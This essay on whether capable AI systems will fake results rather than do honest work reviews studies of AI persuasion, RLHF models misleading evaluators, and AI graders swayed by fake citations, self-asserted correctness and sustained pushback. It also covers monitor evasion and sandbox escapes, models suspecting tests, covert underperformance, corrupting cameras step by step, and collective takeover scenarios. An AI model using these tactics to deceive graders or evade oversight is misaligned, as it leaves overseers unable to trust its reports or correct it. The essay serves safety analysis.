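*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had money at stake. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, they gave about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser and 21 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6.

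AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it said more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practicing against it. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

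Much of the persuasion still came from accurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among the open models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, which supports the view that capability also helps honest persuasion.

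Models were less accurate when developers or instructions pushed them toward persuasion. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to argue with facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. The newer GPT-4o that gained 3.5 points of persuasion also lost about 12.5 points of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found more evidence that false claims were a side effect of making so many claims than that they were the reason people changed their minds.

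That is less reassuring for someone judging results. A false claim can be useful to a faker without being more persuasive than a true one. If it is equally persuasive, a system that failed to reduce assaults can write the same report as one that succeeded, without doing the work. The experiments may make this look easier than it is, because they gave listeners about 14 minutes to consider national policies that few people can check from experience. They didn't test claims that people can easily check for themselves, such as whether the lights on their own street work.

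AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. This seriously limits a political campaign that starts early. But someone faking a good outcome needs the false belief to last only until the outcome is judged, so the fading does little to protect a council that votes the same evening it is briefed.

### Getting people to listen

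The participants in these experiments discussed the assigned topic because the researchers paid them to. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) saw no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign can buy access to the same models.

A field experiment suggests why. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

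The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have moved the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect on the vote could be zero.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The effect on users who did see it was small, which Velez and colleagues put at about 0.07 standard deviations. This is probably because a passing mention is less persuasive than a sustained argument. The chatbot spent a median of 54 words on basic income in those conversations, compared with 212 in the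 open ones. Users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Targeted training and getting people's attention matter more than general capability for changing opinions. Using ten times the computation to build a model makes it less than two points more persuasive, whereas getting people to sit through a real argument made a difference of about 20 points.

However, an AI system that reports on its own work has a chance to persuade every time it is asked for a report. When the council asks how the crime program is going, the system writes the whole answer. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to be balanced or to present social media favorably. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert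 effect on basic income, and 0.10 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later. The rarity of chances to persuade is a good reason to worry less about chatbots swinging elections, but a much weaker reason to worry less about AI systems that brief the people who judge them.

### Winning approval for wrong answers

Most of the evidence on approval starts with *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is human-feedback training. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

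The rewards imitated human judgment. For the questions, they came from reward models trained on people's evaluations. For programming, the model received a reward for passing the two simplest tests, since people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests. 35 freelancers and 10 students then judged work the model produced before and after the training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

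The training barely improved correctness, but approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

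The trained models argued more coherently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set.

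The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious flaws they found in the code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward models saw no story at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't tell whether it had, so they could only reward answers for sounding correct.

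When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Wen and colleagues had defended the missing text as realistic. People do often judge work without checking everything, but that hardly explains why the model being trained couldn't see the missing text either. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the human evaluations. The programming result has held up better than the other two, although the cuts affected about a third of the problems and a tight limit on answer length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

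The dispute leaves a narrower claim that fits the cost formulas. Training teaches a model to win approval for wrong work when the model can't find the right answer or the grader can't recognize it. When the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognize it, being right is the easier way to win approval. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this claim. Models rewarded for actual correctness got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The models started out equally capable, so the difference came from what the training rewarded.

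### Fewer mistakes, but more convincing ones

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of the answers people accept that are wrong. This share depends on how convincing a model's mistakes are and how many it makes. The table shows false trust assuming, for illustration, that evaluators accept 80% of correct answers.

| Model's correct answers | Evaluators accept 41% of wrong answers | Accept 65% | Accept 90% |
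|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 45% | 53% |
| 90% | 5% | 8% | 11% |

A model that is right 90% of the time, even if evaluators miss nearly all of its mistakes, will have a smaller share of wrong answers among those accepted than a model that is right half the time. This is the objection that capability makes honest work easier, applied to what evaluators approve. But harder tasks can cancel this advantage, as they can with cheating rates. If the stronger model is right only half the time on harder tasks, and its mistakes are still as convincing, 53% of the answers evaluators accept will be wrong.

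No experiment has yet measured both numbers across a range of models on work matched to their ability. Greenblatt found that models oversold their work to him, which suggests that this could be happening on hard projects, but that is one user's experience.

### How AI graders go wrong

Developers now often use AI models to grade open-ended work during training, because no program can check it and people are slow. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grader's score as

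score = true quality + bias + random error.

The bias might favor long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be good. Training rewards a higher score from any source, and it has gone wrong when the bias term starts to grow.

Some ways of persuading an AI grader require little capability. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned to state that their answers were correct. Their responses averaged 0.83, but the average fell to 0.42 when an AI grader marked them again with instructions not to reward such claims by themselves. The problem was easy to correct once somebody had noticed it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for such problems by having a stronger grader from a different model family mark the same work. If the two graders' scores diverge during training, the model is probably learning to please the first grader.

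More capable AI graders are better at resisting superficial tricks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI graders that had to choose between two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the weakest model's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of verdicts for the strongest family. Meaningless padding also lost most of its influence on stronger graders. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily misled weak graders, while strong ones were more selective.

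Greater capability doesn't help graders equally with every kind of mistake. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), graders noticed 95% to 98% of the logical fallacies researchers had inserted into answers. But fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every conventional AI grader, including Claude Opus with extra time to reason. A careful reader can spot a fallacy from the text alone but has to look up a citation to find out that it's fake. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a related pattern in OpenAI's o4-mini, which tended to catch errors in concrete mathematical expressions but accept errors in plausible-sounding descriptions of a procedure.

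A grader can also make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive frontier model praised a bug in a program that handled time intervals, while a cheaper model did not. When the two tried to solve the problem themselves, the expensive one succeeded once in three attempts and the cheaper one every time. Three attempts is a tiny sample, but it makes sense that a model would miss an error it tends to make itself. This also suggests checking whether a grader can do a task before trusting it to grade other attempts.

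Arguing with the grader works even better. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that nine AI graders changed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time under simple pushback, and 62% to 91% of the time when an AI model argued with them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most stable verdicts of the nine under mechanical changes to the task, but was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure. Opening with a claim about expert consensus and repeating it, which again doesn't require much intelligence, worked better than trying a series of different tactics. Some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements, since a good judge should respond to a good argument.

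*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Across 4,551 judgments about compliance with rules, elaborate accounts of how the work was done did not make AI overseers miss errors, but they did make some overseers reject correct work. In these tasks the overseer always had the evidence of an error in front of it, which a grader looking at a fake citation does not. Confident presentation seems to matter most when the grader can't see the facts, and this depends more on access to information than on how clever either side is. Wrongly rejecting careful work is also harmful, because it makes it harder to get credit for honest success.

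*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI models that graded answers to questions about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A model can therefore mislead a grader about as effectively by mistake as on purpose. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which tested AI models that grade the work of AI agents, found that giving the grader more computation is only a partial remedy.

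### Advisers for the evaluator

The council could ask another AI model for advice when judging a persuasive system, but an adviser is least useful when it is wrong itself. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

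Letting people do their own research isn't a dependable solution either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. After looking things up online, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

Hearing the other side works better. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias*, showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, although it gave no advantage overall. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people showed the least false trust when they saw both the merits and the faults of an answer. The city could have a second AI system argue that assaults have risen, preferably one from a different developer and with its own access to hospital records. Greater capability wouldn't necessarily favor the persuader, because it would improve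 this critic too.

Evaluators do best when they know something the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias* also reanalyzed earlier experiments with more encouraging results for simple forms of oversight, and found that the human evaluators' extra knowledge had probably helped them succeed. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. It should last longest for local facts, such as whether the new street lights come on at night, and disappear sooner for an economic forecast that nobody on the council could have written.

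## Does the risk of being caught keep faking expensive?

A clerk in a police records office could relabel an assault in under a minute. Few clerks do it, partly because an auditor might notice and they would lose their jobs. One of the main objections to the argument about faking is that the risk of being caught will deter AI in the same way. If a system expects inspectors to catch it and loses a lot when they do, it is better off reducing assaults, no matter how little thought faking takes.

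### How often inspectors have to catch a fake

In the worked example, an honest job has a physical cost of 40 and takes an ordinary system 60 units of thought, while a convincing fake takes 400. For a system 40 times as capable, honest work costs 40 + 60/40 = 41.5, and the fake costs 400/40 = 10 before any penalty. Faking saves the difference of 31.5. If getting caught costs the system 50, honest work is the better choice only when inspectors catch more than 31.5/50, or 63%, of fakes. In the symbols of the cost formulas,

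break-even detection chance = (B − (D − C)/k) / L.

The table shows this figure for three sizes of penalty.

| Capability (k) | L = 30 | L = 50 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| 20 | 77% | 46% | 23% |
| 40 | over 100% | 63% | 32% |
| 100 | over 100% | 73% | 37% |
| Without limit | over 100% | 80% | 40% |

With a penalty of 50, the required detection rate rises towards 80% but never exceeds it, because once thinking takes almost no effort, a fake saves the system only the physical cost of the job, which is 40. Inspectors who reliably caught 81% of fakes would therefore deter a system of any capability. This is a strength of the objection, because deterrence doesn't require perfect inspection.

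But the penalty has to exceed the physical cost. With a penalty of 30, inspectors can't deter any system above k = 34 even if they catch every fake, because paying the penalty costs less than repairing the street lights. Volkswagen's losses, by contrast, were so large that even a small chance of discovery should have deterred it.

In a training program, the penalty is just a number that can be raised, but a larger penalty helps only if inspectors penalize fakes much more often than honest work. Inspectors also accuse honest systems, and if they wrongly penalize 10% of honest jobs, honest work carries an expected penalty of 5. They then have to catch 73% of fakes at k = 40 instead of 63%, and the limit of the required catch rate rises from 80% to 90%.

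If fakes get harder to spot as systems improve, the actual detection rate could also fall while the required rate rises.

### Traces that a weaker AI could notice

Christiano himself gave one of the better reasons to expect detection rates to stay high for a long time. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that developers could probably train systems not to kill people by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. Carl Shulman replied by quoting Christiano's 2018 passage about controlling the sensors and asking whether a system trained this way wouldn't just reprogram the camera.

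Christiano replied that most plausible routes to a corrupted sensor pass through intermediate stages with hints of corruption. A weaker AI could recognize these hints, and the system would get a low reward. "Eventually this will break down, but it seems quite late," he wrote.

Suppose a hospital's AI system for scheduling nurses tries to replace the pictures from the ward cameras. It might have to find out where the hospital stores the video, obtain a password, test an altered picture, switch the feed and delete the record of the switch. An AI checker could flag the request for a camera password as odd for a scheduling system, even without understanding the whole plan. If the checker has an independent 20% chance of noticing each of the five steps, it catches the plan 67% of the time, which would be enough at k = 40. With eight steps, it catches the plan 83% of the time. The arithmetic is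 the same as for many independent sensors, but a single sensor can be enough if corrupting it takes many steps.

Penalties for the early steps also make the complete plan harder to learn. Trial and error builds on partial successes, and a system that loses reward whenever it asks for the password never practices switching the feed. This protection weakens when a system can work out the whole plan before acting. It also weakens as each step gets harder to notice. If the chance of catching each step falls from 20% to 5%, the checker catches the five-step plan only 23% of the time.

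Christiano's "quite late" may not mean many years. He thought people could avoid such failures for "a long subjective time", but expected the world to be changing extremely fast by then. In his median scenario, people would solve the main problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Where they didn't, he still expected them to prevent blatant failures such as corrupted sensors for most of that time.

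Shulman doubted that such a halfway state would last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation of Facebook users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He thought early detection is valuable mainly because it gives people time to fix the underlying problem, so its eventual failure matters less.

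Christiano assumes in his reply that people have some AI that behaves well and can do the checking. He also leaves open what a system learns when a checker catches it.

### What a penalty teaches

Christiano took up that question four years later in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk at a research workshop. He listed ways for an AI system to get undeserved reward, ordered from mild to extreme. A system can flatter its evaluators, write code that fools their simple tests, or falsify logs to hide its errors. It can also replace the program people use to log in to a server, so that anyone investigating remotely sees nothing wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems collectively take control away from people, and nobody can go back and lower a reward.

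An audience member asked why a system would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano thought it probably wouldn't escalate steadily. People would eventually discover and penalize many of the milder tricks, so those tricks are mistakes for a system that cares about its final reward. The system could learn from them not to cheat, or it could learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people detect. He said it was unclear which it would learn, since either would stop it from doing the things that people punish.

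He credited this fork to Cotra. In her 2022 essay, she argued that if Magma gave its model Alex negative rewards for warning signs of bad behavior, Alex would probably learn to wait until it was confident of succeeding.

Suppose a developer starts with 100 systems, of which 60 are honest, 20 cheat immediately and 20 wait until nobody can catch them. The developer discards every system it catches cheating, which removes the 20 impatient ones and reduces the share of cheats from 40% to 25%. But the observed rate of cheating falls to zero, so the developer loses the evidence that anything was wrong. Christiano made a similar point about systems that seize control of a single computer for half a minute. Such failures would be a great source of evidence if developers left them alone, but training against them might teach systems that if they misbehave, they should do it on a larger scale.

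Penalties can still help. Patience requires a system to care about something beyond the current task, recognize a good opportunity and pass up smaller ones, whereas enough penalties would eliminate the habits that some of Greenblatt's readers described. Christiano described his conclusions as fairly plausible, with probabilities in the tens of percent, and expected researchers to get clear experimental evidence beforehand if the problem was real.

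This assumes that somebody can still impose the penalty. If a system has a chance p of blocking it, the detection risk shrinks from qL to q(1 − p)L. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of fakes and the penalty is 50. If the system can't block the penalty, the detection risk is 45, which deters a system of any capability. With more than a 30% chance of blocking it, the risk falls below 31.5 and faking becomes the better choice at k = 40. If the system is certain to block it, faking takes only the 10 units of thought, even if inspectors discover every fake.

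Many systems may also become able to block a penalty at the same time. In Christiano's talk, other AI systems do most of the policing, so a single system that tries to seize control loses because the others stop it or alert people. If they all expect the others to join in, none of them is deterred. He compared this to a coup, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the other officers seem likely to do. The systems' expectations could change if a war made it harder for people to notice and respond to problems, or if a few systems visibly defected. A long record of good behavior from systems that expected to be stopped would then be poor evidence of how they would behave once they expected others to join in.

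### Models that suspect a test

A system that can tell when people are checking its work can cheat only when they aren't. Suppose inspectors thoroughly check 65 of every 100 jobs, chosen at random, and catch every fake among them. If the system can't tell which jobs they will check, each fake has a 65% chance of being caught, which is just enough to deter the system at k = 40. If it can tell, it does those 65 jobs honestly and fakes the other 35 at no risk.

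UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as people want. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere when the model considers that it might be being tested.

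How much weaker the deterrent becomes depends on how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. A model that suspects a test everywhere can't use its suspicion to choose when to cheat, so it has a reason to behave well all the time. Suppose half of a model's jobs are tests and it suspects a test in 95% of them. If it also suspects a test in 90% of real jobs, then a third of the jobs that seem real to it are tests, and cheating on them is still risky. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real jobs, about 5% of the jobs that seem real are tests. The rate of suspicion in tests is 95% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

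Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a security incident during AISI's testing in July. Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, through software they relied on. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

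A model that believes it is in a simulation doesn't think its actions harm anyone, and it may not expect a penalty either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, any model could excuse bad behavior by claiming it thought it was in a simulation.

### Can the checkers keep up?

Inspectors can use better AI too, so the relevant comparison is between the best available checker and the system it is checking. AISI has been tracking one kind of checking, in which an AI monitor reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

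*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes an experiment in which AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for the models AISI had tested earlier. The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts.

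These figures measure what models can do when asked, and they exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which supports Christiano's point that elaborate plans leave more traces.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes it down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. A plan to falsify last winter's assaults might well take less thought than a 40-minute problem. Newer models are also better at following instructions to leave specific material out of their reasoning, though they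 struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Giving the monitor more to read seems to help a lot. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, a document that describes a model's safety tests. According to the quoted passages, the new models were generally harder to monitor than earlier ones, and in some tests they more often evaded monitors that read only their reasoning. But they rarely evaded monitors that saw the full record of both reasoning and actions. If this holds outside the tests, a city could recover much of the lost detection by giving its checkers better access, without waiting for more intelligent ones.

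Monitors mostly look for forbidden actions, but judging whether work is good can be much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed clearly. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance.

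With just 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, so even Fable 5's score is only modest evidence of ability. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strong results on those tests don't guarantee a good score on this one.

*TASTE* doesn't include attempts to deceive, and the answers it scores as correct are opinions. One reader objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered view. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Still, a checker that can barely tell a strong proposal from a weak one is unlikely to notice when a more capable system deliberately submits a weak one that looks strong.

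AI does much better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. Their methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

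The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The experiment had several defenses against cheating. The agents had to do well on three to five tests at once, and each result was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the agent closed. The overall score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so an agent that reached perfection on three tests but made no progress on a fourth would score zero. An ordinary average would give it 0.75. When the agents optimized for only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before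 it ran, a second one checked that the agent had described the method truthfully, and the agents couldn't access the hidden test.

So checkers can keep up when people have already decided what to measure and can hide some of the measurements. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can hand such work even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can verify the result. People would still have to decide which measurements are worth improving and whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models. TASTE suggests that people can't yet rely on AI for such decisions.

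The checker may also underperform on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that one of OpenAI's leading models did this. Christiano's reply to Shulman relied on well-behaved AI, and a checker that underperformed on purpose would lower the detection rate without anyone noticing. People could test for this by planting known fakes and counting how many the checker reports, provided it can't tell the planted fakes from real ones.

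### Seventy-two days

Detection can fail to deter a system if it comes too late, even when it is certain. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it reached a page with a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page didn't describe the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

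Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28 and disclosed it on October 9. The evidence had gone unnoticed for 72 days. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, so by luck it probably did little harm. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

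Nothing suggests that the model was trying to win a better verdict, so this wasn't a faked outcome in the sense used here. But it shows that a complete record doesn't help until somebody reads it, and a delay that long would matter a great deal if a system had been faking its results. Suppose the city's AI system files a crime report every week and saves 31.5 units by faking each one, as at k = 40. If inspectors are certain to discover the fraud but take ten weeks, the system saves 315 units before it loses 50. Even if they take only two weeks, it saves 63, which is more than it loses.

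The city could charge the penalty for every false report it discovers, which would make ten weeks of fraud cost 500. This deters an accountant, who will still be the same person in ten weeks. But an AI developer may have replaced the model by then, and retraining the new model can't deter the old one. Discovering the fraud late also can't reverse a council vote that relied on the false report, and training may already have rewarded the system for many similar fakes.

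Faster detection is possible, but someone has to set it up in advance. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing only after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

### Keeping up a lie

A slow inspector may still catch a fake eventually, because a lie usually takes continued work. Repairing the city's street lights keeps the streets safer for years with some maintenance, but if the city's AI system invents a fall in assaults, it has to make each later month's figures consistent with the invented ones and answer any questions that come up.

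Suppose this upkeep takes an ordinary system 60 units of thought a month. At k = 40, that comes to 1.5 a month on top of the 10 for the original fake, so after 21 months the fake has taken as much as the honest job. But upkeep is almost entirely thinking, so it shrinks as k grows, and it can't by itself protect the city from a very capable system. At k = 400, the honest job takes about 40 units, while the fake takes 1 unit to create and 0.15 a month to maintain, so the fake's total stays lower for nearly 22 years.

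The longer exposure gives better protection. If each month brings an independent 5% chance of discovery, the total chance passes 63% after 20 months and 80% after 32, which is enough for a penalty of 50 to deter a system of any capability. If a more skillful faker reduced the monthly chance to 0.5%, the total would take almost 27 years to reach 80%. These figures also assume that discovery would be as bad for the system after several years as it would be today.

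A system that fakes progress every year has to tell a bigger lie each time, which makes the lie harder to hide. Suppose the city really has 1,400 assaults a year and its system reports a 10% fall each year. The first report is only 140 assaults too low. By the fifth, the official figure is 827, and the system has to explain away 573 assaults. Residents and hospitals are much more likely to notice a gap of that size. The system could stop the lie from growing by reporting no further progress, but then it would lose the good verdicts it was trying to get.

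A lie can also be temporary. The system might invent good winter figures to get through the council's annual review, then spend the next year repairing the lights so that the figures are roughly true by the time anyone checks them. It has to do the real work as well as the faking, but it gets the good verdict a year early. This would appeal most to a system that could do the job honestly but not before the deadline.

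The difficulty of keeping up a lie matters only if the system still has something to lose later. Much of AI training ends with a score at the end of the task, so a fake only has to go undetected until then. Developers could withhold part of the reward until they have checked the result months later. A lie would then take more effort to keep up, but training would also be slower, and a developer racing its competitors has a strong reason to use the score it can get today.
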